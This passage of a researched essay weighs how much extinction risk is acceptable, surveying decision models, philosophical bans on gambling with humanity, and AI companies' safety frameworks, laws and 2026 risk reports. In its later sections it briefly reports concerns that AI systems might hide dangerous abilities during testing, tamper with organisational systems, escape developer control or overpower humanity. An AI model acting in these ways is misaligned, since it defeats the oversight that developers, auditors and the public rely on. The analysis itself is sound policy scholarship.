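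Even very cautious people wouldn't reach the strictest limits by weighing costs and benefits. To bring the acceptable risk in this example down to 1 in 100 million, the exponent would have to be about 10 million instead of 2. Someone that cautious would rather see one new species for certain than have a 99.9999% chance of seeing 100. Anyone who wants such a strict limit needs a different reason, such as the value of future generations.

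### When the future might be worse than extinction

The discussion so far has assumed that extinction is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew considers the possibility that humanity instead survives in misery, for example under an oligarchy that enslaves almost everyone. Risk aversion can then favour extinction.

Pettigrew's example has four possible futures. Utility measures total human happiness minus suffering, and the last column shows the weight that a cautious person who uses *p*^1.5 gives each future.

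| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| A middling future | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 67 |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

With ordinary probabilities, the happy future adds 10¹⁴ and the miserable one subtracts 10¹², so survival is much better than extinction. With the cautious weights, the happy future adds only about 3 × 10¹¹ and the miserable one subtracts 1.5 × 10¹². The total is then negative, so the future as a whole counts as worse than extinction.

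Pettigrew adds that someone choosing for a group should give extra weight to its most cautious members. For example, a climber leading a roped party of eight should turn back from a dangerous ascent if three of the eight would refuse the risk, even though the other five would accept it. Most people are fairly cautious, so on this view even a bold person should choose cautiously for humanity.

In the published version, Pettigrew offers this as a challenge to longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top priority, and not as an argument for hastening extinction. The result depends heavily on invented numbers. The cautious person would favour survival again if the miserable future were a tenth as likely, or if art, science and other achievements made the happy future two to three times as valuable.

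*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that people who fear a terrible future could work to prevent it without ending humanity. It adds that today's choices affect who will exist and how cautious those people will be, so there is no fixed set of attitudes to respect. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues that nobody has found an acceptable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when the choice determines who exists. The climbers all exist whether or not their leader turns back, but most of the people in a billion-year future would never exist if humanity died out.

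A milder version of Pettigrew's point still matters for AI. Suppose that in the earlier example, with utilities of 0.9, 1 and 0, launching AI also has a 1% chance of creating a lasting world with a utility of −1. With a weight of *p*², the acceptable extinction risk then falls from 5.1% to 3.1%.

### How much future generations count

Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, while Jones includes them but discounts their utility. If he puts more weight on the future and AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls. For instant infinite consumption and a γ of 3, it drops from 2.6% to 0.9%, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears.

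If AI does halve the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk to about 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. In a simpler example from Jones, without discounting, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live, so twice as many people are alive at any time. A planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this.

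That result assumes that people would never live longer without AI. Suppose instead that, without AI, ordinary medicine would double lifespans in 200 years and humanity would last a million years. AI would then improve only the first 200 of those years, and the acceptable risk would fall from 50% to about 1 in 10,000.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their cost-benefit analysis. If preventing future people from existing were an overwhelming loss, governments might have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, for example by building sealed underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would reject such policies, so a democratic government has good reason to start with benefits to living people when it decides what to spend on safety. Voters' opposition is a weaker reason to ignore future people when deciding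 whether to risk extinction, because refusing a gamble may require much less sacrifice from people today.

People alive today may also want humanity to continue after they die. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepts that many do, and suggests treating existing people's interests as only one part of a fuller moral view.

### Who gains and who takes the risk

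Adding up everyone's utility can hide large disagreements about how much risk to accept. In Jones's yearly model with a γ of 2, someone with half the average consumption would want to use AI for 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. Someone with average consumption would accept a 4% chance, and someone with twice the average would refuse to use AI. Poorer people would accept more risk because they benefit more from extra consumption.

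The acceptable risk also depends on age. In Bostrom's model, if research reduces the launch risk by a tenth each year, a person who expects to live another ten years should accept a launch at a risk of about 48%, while someone who expects another sixty should wait until the risk falls to about 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, including the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch. But everyone would face the same launch, so a date that suits the old exposes the young to a risk they would refuse, and none of these models requires anyone's consent.

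The averages also count a shared catastrophe the same as separate deaths. Bostrom notes that the launch risk could be read as the expected share of the population that dies. By the same formula, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would be acceptable if the other 4% could then expect to live 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 56 years. Jones likewise acknowledges that his planner is indifferent between 10% of people dying and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower his cutoffs.

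Companies have no reason to choose as the planner would. Jones observes that AI laboratories impose large costs on others that they don't bear themselves, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### Utilities outside human experience

Jones's value for a year of life comes from how people deal with small risks, which Shulman and Thornley say are often around 1 in 10,000. Like HSE's value for preventing a death, it can't simply be extended to large risks, such as the roughly one-in-three chance of extinction that Jones's logarithmic planner accepts. At $10 million per life, $3.3 million would compensate a person for a one-in-three chance of death, but almost nobody would accept that offer.

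The choice of utility function matters most for levels of prosperity that nobody has experienced. Suppose people could gamble once on a permanent rise in consumption, with no other growth. To double their consumption, they should accept an extinction risk of up to 10% with logarithmic utility and 8% with a γ of 2. For a 55-fold rise, the limits are 40% and 14%. For unlimited consumption, logarithmic utility allows any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing, while a γ of 2 still allows only 14%.

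The lifespans in Bostrom's paper raise the same difficulty. He acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die at once. To allow for this, he assumes that extra years of life lose value at a rate typical of health economics studies, but those studies did not cover lifespans as long as 1,400 years.

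## Are some gambles with humanity wrong at any odds?

Jones's boldest planner would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for enough economic growth. Some philosophers think nobody has the right to make that trade. They hold that gambling with humanity is wrong at any odds, or that it needs a different kind of justification from showing that the benefits outweigh the harms.

### The ban on staking humanity

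The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed the strictest rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He argued that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" may never become "a stake in the hazards of action", as quoted in *technology philosophy and faith* in the Claremont Review of Books.

Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, had already explained why older ethics could not supply such a rule. Kant told people to act only on principles that they could will as a universal law without contradicting themselves. But there is no contradiction in the idea that humanity will end, or that people today might sacrifice the existence of later generations for their own happiness. Jonas therefore argued that the first duty is to make sure that beings who can have duties continue to exist, because there can be no duties without them.

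Jonas thought this duty would hold even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness, and he conceded that its ultimate grounding "can only be metaphysical". Not everyone will be persuaded, because Jonas would require humanity to carry on even in Pettigrew's example, where a billion miserable years are worse than extinction.

His argument from ignorance relies less on metaphysics. People's power to change the world has outgrown their ability to predict the results, and Jonas saw this as a reason for restraint. In the German extracts from his book collected in *Hans Jonas*, he advises giving more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of salvation. He also accepts that people may sometimes stake everything others have to prevent the greatest evil, but not to achieve the greatest good. Most great technological ventures aim at progress, so they don't qualify for this exception, and a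 company could not justify a risk of extinction by promising faster growth.

Jonas might have refused some of the prizes too. The 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's calculation resemble a prospect that Jonas discussed in 1972. He argued that if people stopped dying, they would also have to stop having children, and no one would see the world for the first time anymore.

The American journalist Jonathan Schell argued for a similar ban for different reasons in *The fate of the Earth* (1982). He was writing about nuclear war, which scientists thought might cause human extinction. He argued that the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite", and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity, so a small chance of extinction is morally the same as a certainty. He also argued that people have no right to gamble when losing would end humanity.

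If extinction is infinitely bad, as the argument from infinity assumes, a 50% chance of it and a 1 in a trillion chance have the same expected loss. A treaty that dismantled half the world's warheads and cut the risk from 2% to 1% would then achieve nothing, which no opponent of nuclear weapons would want to claim. Schell's point about the end of the game is a reason to treat extinction as far worse than other losses, but it doesn't require the loss to be infinite. If the loss is very large but finite, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% halves the expected loss.

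Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, defends a version of Jonas's ban that treats the loss from extinction as enormous but finite. Gambles that risk extinction would almost always fail a proper cost-benefit analysis. Repeating the analysis for every project would be impractical, and people might take the gambles too lightly, so Rendall concludes that societies would do better to rule them out altogether. This argument makes the ban easier to accept, but it also makes the ban a shortcut for cost-benefit analysis. Someone who could show that a particular gamble made extinction less likely would therefore have a good reason to set the ban aside.

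### Choosing without reliable odds

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a less absolute rule in 1980, during the Cold War. A superpower could keep its nuclear weapons and run a smaller risk of nuclear war, or give them up and run a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Kavka thought expected utility could not settle the choice because nobody had trustworthy numbers for either risk. The maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, would favour disarmament even if war was very unlikely and domination almost certain.

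Under Kavka's disaster avoidance principle, the chooser should minimise the chance that any disaster happens. The principle applies only when the chooser can rank the possible disasters by severity and likelihood but can't reliably measure the differences. The disasters must also all be extremely bad and too probable to dismiss, and the worst must not be vastly worse than the others. Kavka believed that nuclear deterrence met these conditions and was therefore permissible on utilitarian grounds.

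Much depends on the condition that the disasters be comparable. If domination would be half as bad as nuclear war, it makes sense to worry mainly about how likely each is. But if nuclear war could end humanity while domination might last fifty years, a person who cares about future generations will deny that the two are comparable. No policy made either outcome certain, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) observed, so the choice between policies was never as stark as the slogan "better red than dead" suggested.

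Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, defends maximin for a narrower set of cases in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He takes three conditions from John Rawls, the American political philosopher who used maximin in his theory of justice:

- the choosers have no reliable information about the probabilities
- they care little about gains above the minimum that they can guarantee
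- the other options have outcomes that they could not accept

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic possibilities, so that nobody has to plan around fantasies.

In an example from Rendall, a doctor can treat a patient's moderate acne with drug A, which will relieve it, or drug B, which has a 90% chance of clearing it up and a 10% chance of killing the patient. Even with these odds, the doctor should choose A. Suppose instead that the doctor knows only that B has killed some patients, not how many. Clear skin is worth little more than relieved acne, and death is unacceptable. The case then meets all of Gardiner's conditions, and the doctor can choose A without guessing the probability of death.

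A gamble with humanity may not meet the conditions for using maximin. A dying person who might be cured by a new technology cares a great deal about gains above the present minimum, so the second condition fails for that person even if it holds for someone young and rich. The third condition assumes that a safer option exists. If people might die out whichever option they choose, maximin gives no reason to prefer one option over another.

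*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about precaution even in standard environmental cases, and suggests that a handful of practices from navigation do better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the principle but argues that precaution should rest on giving more attention to worse outcomes, even when the probabilities are known, rather than on a dislike of unknown probabilities. This need not mean ignoring better outcomes. A planner who only gives bad outcomes extra weight still weighs them against good ones, as in the earlier example in which squaring the probabilities cut the acceptable extinction risk from 10% to 5.1%.

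### What each exposed person is owed

A planner who adds up harms and benefits can offset one person's danger with another person's gain. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, objects that showing a risk is acceptable as an impersonal quantity does not show why it is acceptable to expose a particular person to it. He holds that everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by others. Other considerations can override this right, but someone has to give those reasons.

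Hansson illustrates the difference in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* with a gas leak at a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise they must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Expected deaths are 0.9 if they send him and ten if they release the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because putting so much of the danger on one person would be unfair.

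Hansson doubts that consent, which would be the simplest way to justify a risk, can work as a general requirement. If every exposed person had a veto, anyone could stop their neighbours from driving or heating their homes with coal. With 8 billion people exposed, somebody would refuse, and infants could not answer. When every option is risky, including doing nothing, somebody could veto each one.

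Philosophers sometimes replace actual consent with the consent that people would give in a fair discussion. Hansson replies that reasonable people follow different rules for choosing under risk. Even Jones's planners, who all maximised expected utility, disagreed about how much extinction risk to accept. Unless the people in the imagined discussion share a rule, nobody can say what they would agree to.

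Hansson's alternative requires an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of everyone exposed. A rule that each person must gain from every risk others impose on them would end road traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. These can be the same risk, as when two people accept each other's driving, or different risks, as when someone who lives beside one factory uses the products of another. But even with these exchanges, a society could give all the dangerous work to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society, so Hansson also requires the system to be equitable.

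An extinction gamble could pass this test, but few of those described so far would. In Bostrom's model, a launch date that suited the old was too risky for the young. A higher average life expectancy would not answer a young person's objection. Developers would have to show that the young gained too, or make the arrangement fair by compensating them. They would have to do the same for people in countries that bore the risk but received few of the benefits.

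### Shared risks and separate complaints

The idea that a risk must be justified to each person is part of contractualism. According to contractualists such as the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person objects on their own behalf, and contractualists do not add the complaints together. This protects the repairman, whose complaint about a 90% risk is much stronger than any single neighbour's complaint about a risk of 1 in 1,000.

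The same feature causes trouble when everyone faces one danger. Many contractualists measure a complaint by the person's chance of harm before anyone knows the result. The 10,000 neighbours could face the gas in two ways:

| How the gas spreads | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| It threatens each person independently | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
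| The wind takes it over the whole town or away from it | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

Each neighbour has the same complaint in both rows. If only these complaints count, a gamble with the whole town is no worse than 10,000 separate gambles. The number of people at risk wouldn't matter either, so a 1 in 1,000 risk to all of humanity would be no harder to justify than the same risk to one person.

Contractualists could instead consider the complaints people would have after the event. If the risks are independent, somebody will almost certainly die and have a strong complaint, whereas if the town shares a single risk, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will have a complaint about being harmed. Discounting the complaints by the chance that anyone will have them therefore makes the shared risk look better, which is even further from the view that extinction deserves special caution.

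One answer is that a person can have more to object to in a risk of everyone dying together than in the same risk of dying alone. Someone who dies alone leaves behind a family, a town and perhaps unfinished work that others can continue, all of which would be lost if everyone died. This argument doesn't require adding up different people's complaints. But the extra objection depends on how much people care about what survives them, so someone who cares only about their own life has no extra objection.

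Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and people who never exist cannot complain. On some views, it would not be wrong for everyone alive to agree to die out, because they would wrong nobody. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue instead that extinction would wrong earlier people who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. This gives a contractualist a reason to object even to a unanimous decision, though it's hard to say how much risk the dead could reasonably object to.

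### Putting survival first

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) gives priority to survival without banning gambles. Its "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom argues that because so many future lives are at stake, even a tiny change in that probability matters more than almost any ordinary benefit. The rule is for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, whereas his later calculation about superintelligence counted only people alive today.

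Maxipok and Jonas's ban disagree when a dangerous project would prevent a greater danger. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity but would remove an existing 1 in 100 chance. A planner who follows maxipok would go ahead, because the project raises humanity's chance of survival from 99% to 99.9%. Jonas's ban would still forbid the project because it makes humanity the stake.

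Maxipok can also be very strict. It would rule out a project that cured most diseases but raised the chance of existential catastrophe by one in a trillion. Bostrom avoids such verdicts by calling maxipok a rule of thumb, since there are moral goals besides preventing existential catastrophe. But he doesn't say how large a benefit would justify an exception, so the hardest trade-offs still need weighing.

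Bostrom also distinguishes maxipok from maximin. Nobody can eliminate existential risk, because vacuum decay that began in a distant galaxy might reach Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever people do. Under maximin, they should choose whatever is best if the end is near, which Bostrom says implies that everyone should start partying. Gardiner can avoid this by treating vacuum decay as unrealistic, but a maximin planner still has no reason to prefer a 1% chance of extinction from a realistic threat to a 10% chance.

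### When every option carries a risk

Almost any act could conceivably end humanity. Planting a new strain of wheat might spread an unknown disease, and delaying a train might keep a diplomat from a meeting that would have prevented a war. A ban on every act with even the smallest chance of ending humanity would therefore forbid almost everything.

Defenders of a ban could exempt very small probabilities, but the thresholds philosophers have proposed for ignoring risks face difficulties. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* adds one specific to rights. As the American philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out, traditional theories of rights hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. A theory that sets no minimum for harms has no obvious way to set one for probabilities, so any limit would have to come from outside the theory.

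Rendall would restrict the ban to a few dangers with a well-understood cause, such as nuclear war and severe climate change. This fits Jonas's wording, since he gave "well-grounded possibilities of disaster" priority over equally well-grounded hopes and distinguished them from "mere fearful fantasies". But Jonas also regarded nuclear reactors as an apocalyptic threat, so his list would probably have been longer. With this restriction, somebody must also judge how plausible a disaster is before the ban applies. The ban might not have covered the RHIC collider, because a strangelet disaster needed four unlikely conditions to hold at once.

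Refusing to act can also be dangerous, as when a fixed limit forbids the asteroid-deflection system. Defenders of the ban can reply that imposing a risk is morally different from failing to prevent one. Most people accept this distinction in ordinary life. They believe, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save two others.

The reply is weaker when the same people face both dangers. The organ donor would die for someone else's benefit, but a project that lowered humanity's total risk would make the people it endangered safer. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Jonas's reasons for the ban. If the first duty is to ensure that humanity continues, a rule that makes extinction more likely defeats its own purpose. Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years as the Sun grows hotter, so people who refused every dangerous technology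 forever would die out anyway.

A ban on any action that might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, can also forbid every available option. Rendall cites an example by the philosopher Neil Manson. High greenhouse gas emissions might cause runaway warming, but cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and lead to nuclear war. If both disasters are infinitely bad and any chance of either is enough to trigger the ban, it rules out both cutting emissions and not cutting them. The economist William Nordhaus warned that the same thinking could justify preventive wars against countries that might become a threat in the distant future.

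Schell used the danger of extinction to argue against nuclear weapons. McMahan noted that defenders of deterrence could have appealed to the same danger if they believed that only the threat of retaliation was preventing a Soviet nuclear attack.

Comparing the evidence on each side usually resolves the conflict. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, while the argument that cutting emissions could lead to nuclear war rests on a series of guesses. Rendall therefore thinks precaution favours cutting emissions. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, reads Jonas in a way that rules out this comparison. He describes Jonas's principle as more radical than the precautionary principle in law, because a merely possible catastrophe is enough to trigger it. If that is right, Jonas has no good answer to Manson. Rendall's reading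 is easier to defend, but it makes the verdict depend on roughly how likely each disaster is.

### One vaccine, seven verdicts

Suppose scientists develop a vaccine that spreads from person to person and would protect everyone against engineered pandemics, but it might mutate after release and kill everyone. Without it, an engineered pandemic might strike in the next fifty years. In most such pandemics, a quarter of humanity would die and the survivors would recover.

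| Choice | Chance that everyone dies | Chance that a quarter of humanity dies |
|---|---|---|
| Release the vaccine | 3 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Hold it back | 1 in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 |

Kavka and Gardiner meant their principles for people without reliable odds. To apply them here, we can assume the decision-makers trust only the ranking of these figures.

| Approach | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among people alive today | Release | 24 million deaths if released, 108 million if held back |
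| Jonas | Hold back | Releasing it would make humanity the stake |
| Schell | Hold back, or no verdict | Nobody may gamble with extinction, but the expected loss is infinite either way |
| Kavka | Release | The chance of any disaster is 0.3% if released, 5.1% if held back |
| Gardiner | No verdict | The worst case is extinction either way |
| Hansson | Release, if everyone gains fairly | The average person's risk of death falls from 1.35% to 0.3% |
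| Bostrom's maxipok | Hold back | The chance of extinction is 0.1% if held back, 0.3% if released |

Hansson's verdict could change for people on a remote island that no pandemic would reach. The vaccine would expose them to a new 0.3% risk and give them little in return, so the rest of the world would owe them a justification. Gardiner's verdict could change if the decision-makers concluded that a pandemic could not realistically kill everyone. The worst outcome of holding back would then be losing a quarter of humanity, so maximin would favour holding back.

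Kavka and Bostrom disagree because they compare the two disasters differently. Let *E* be the number of times worse extinction is than losing a quarter of humanity. Releasing the vaccine has the lower expected harm if

3 × *E* < 1 × *E* + 50, so *E* < 25

If only deaths count, extinction is four times as bad as the other disaster, and the scientists should release the vaccine. If the 10¹⁷ future lives in Kent's calculation also count, extinction is about 50 million times as bad, and they should withhold it. Kavka's principle would then no longer apply, because the disasters would not be comparable.

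If further research cut the vaccine's extinction risk to 1 in 2,000, maxipok would also favour releasing it, as would an expected-value calculation, however bad it assumed extinction to be. Jonas's ban, taken literally, would still forbid the release, even though withholding the vaccine would make humanity twice as likely to die out.

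## What limits do AI developers and governments apply?

Companies that build advanced AI seldom publish risk figures, whereas the scientists with the vaccine had at least rough figures for both dangers. Most of these companies have promised to add safeguards once their systems reach certain abilities, and governments have so far relied on these promises instead of setting their own numerical limit.

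### One critical try or many releases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that developers must make AI safe on the "first critical try". In his view, developers can fix a weak system that misbehaves and try again, but everyone will die if the first system capable of overpowering humanity misbehaves. This would make advanced AI a single irreversible gamble, however many harmless systems came before it.

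*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons why developers may be unable to learn from accidents as airlines did. An AI system's abilities can improve suddenly, before safeguards are ready. The system might also hide a dangerous ability during testing, and competition might push companies to put speed before safety.

OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it no longer expects a single moment when AI becomes able to change the world. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and it plans to make each one safe by learning from the one before.

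Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with Yudkowsky in 2022 that the first critical try has to succeed, but said people can learn something from earlier failures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that when Christiano joined OpenAI's board in 2026, he still expected humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment.

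The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. A clean record can't settle it, because even a hundred releases without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per release was below about 3%. That bound would apply to the next release only if that release resembled the others. Developers can learn more from small failures, which are common, but they can't learn from a system too weak to seize control what a stronger one would do if it could.

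### Safeguards tied to abilities

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their systems would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies were free to base these thresholds on estimates of risk, on what a system can do, or on other factors.

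Most AI developers based their limits on what a system can do, and published these capability thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds concerns AI that improves AI. A system crosses it if it makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI says it would halt further development at critical thresholds like this one.

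A model's abilities are only a rough guide to its risk. A model that can help design a virus becomes more dangerous if more people want to misuse it, even if its test scores stay the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that capability thresholds often omit such external conditions, which makes it harder to justify a particular level of safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% for a criterion it never mentioned and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

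The companies scored very poorly on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company says it will accept. Only Meta, OpenAI and xAI reached a score of 10%. Several companies described a harm they wanted to prevent, but none said what probability of that harm they would accept.

| Company | Harm described in its framework | Score for risk tolerance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud | 22% | 21% |
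| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 16% | 33% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from misuse only | 13% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", not defined | below 10% | 20% |

These scores measure written commitments, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. The criteria also come from an earlier SaferAI proposal, so a low score partly shows that a company took a different approach. Anthropic replaced the policy behind its score in February 2026. The absence of probabilities is harder to dismiss, because readers can confirm it without accepting SaferAI's criteria.

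### The case for a number

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, proposes stating the limit as probability times severity per unit of time, such as a maximum expected number of deaths per year. Until analysts can measure severity that well, Campos and colleagues would accept a numerical limit on the probability of a described disaster. Their example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that limit, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be 65%.

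A stated limit would let a company work out how good its safeguards need to be. Suppose the limit for a disastrous cyberattack is 1% a year, and a new model would create a 20% chance without safeguards. The safeguards must then prevent 95% of these attacks. If they can prevent only 80%, the company must limit itself to models that would create at most a 5% chance without them. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few ways to reduce the worst risks, so in practice they would mainly have to limit what their models can do.

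Every company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it states that level. Campos and colleagues argue that an explicit figure would let outsiders see the level and object to it. Without a figure, the accepted risk can rise gradually as models improve, and nobody can show when a company broke its own rule.

The main argument against a numerical limit today is that nobody can measure the risk well enough to apply one. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may span a very broad range. If credible estimates of a model's risk run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a developer can't use a limit of 1 in 10,000 to decide whether to release it. A company might also pick whichever estimate suited it.

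A risk limit can be useful even when estimates of the risk are uncertain. American regulators kept their limit for rocket launches even though launch sites analysing the same scenario had produced estimates up to 1,000 times apart. But they had thousands of past launches to learn from, and a rocket crash can't end humanity. In 2024 Leonie Koessler and colleagues recommended a compromise in which companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. Outsiders would then at least have a reason for each threshold, which they could dispute.

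Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the numerical limit through a democratic process, as they do for aircraft. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) cite Chauncey Starr's view that in a democracy, technologists should measure risks and let others decide which are acceptable. They also accuse AI companies of using a supposed arms race with China, and "speculative" existential risks, to loosen safety standards for military systems. People who disagree about whether AI could end humanity can still agree that its developers shouldn't choose the limit.

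### Marginal risk

Many companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. The baseline might be the company's previous model, a competitor's model or the world before such systems existed. The comparison makes sense for a single release. For example, if a textbook already explains how to make a poison, withholding a chatbot that repeats the textbook protects hardly anyone.

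The trouble comes when the baseline moves. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 10,000 a year, and companies may release any model that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. Each release looks harmless beside the one before. After fifty releases, the risk is

1/10,000 × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 1.2% per year

The risk is now 117 times the original, although every company has followed the rule. If the baseline had stayed at 1 in 10,000, the second release would have broken the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

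Competitors can also lower each other's standards. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might require weaker safeguards of itself if another developer built equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small." OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. If one company relaxes its safeguards for this reason, its rivals can use that as a reason to relax theirs.

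Marginal comparisons work better in some older industries. Under a rule used in European transport, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the risk per journey shouldn't rise. American reactor regulators limit a plant's risk to a fraction of the risk its neighbours face from other sources, mostly things like cars and disease, so building more reactors barely changes the baseline. But an AI company that compares its model with a rival's is using a baseline that the AI industry itself keeps raising.

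### Laws and voluntary accords

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, whose final version appeared in July 2025. Signatories must divide each main risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do, and explain which tiers they consider acceptable and why. They must also leave a safety margin. The code requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be in words. Each company proposes its own acceptance criteria, and the code sets no maximum probability of harm.

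California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

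SB 53 and HSE's criterion for British industrial sites both use a figure of 50 deaths, but only HSE's criterion includes a frequency, which is once in 5,000 years. SB 53 also puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same legal category as one that kills everyone, so it gives developers no reason to be stricter about extinction.

According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines could discourage precise promises, because it is easier to show that a company broke a 1 in 10,000 limit than that it failed to keep risks "acceptable".

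In September 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether these will include a numerical limit on risk. If they don't, auditors may be able to confirm that a company followed its procedures but not determine how much risk those procedures allow.

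### What "low" risk meant in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in its own models as low. This is the risk that models might use their access inside an organisation to tamper with its systems or decisions, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The rating covers the models that Anthropic had by 15 July 2026, not the more powerful systems it might build next.

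Anthropic reached this rating by breaking the risk into smaller claims and rating those in words too. For example, it thought its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If they did have it, Anthropic thought people were "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

Readers can attach very different numbers to these words. Suppose hidden misalignment of this kind would cause a catastrophe unless someone stopped it. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60% gets a risk of

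5% × 40% = 2%

Another reader might take the same words to mean 0.1% and 80%, which gives 0.02%, a hundred times less. Even the lower figure would be far above Russell's limit, if that limit were applied to this kind of catastrophe.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that two earlier models carried little risk of sabotage. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's next report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

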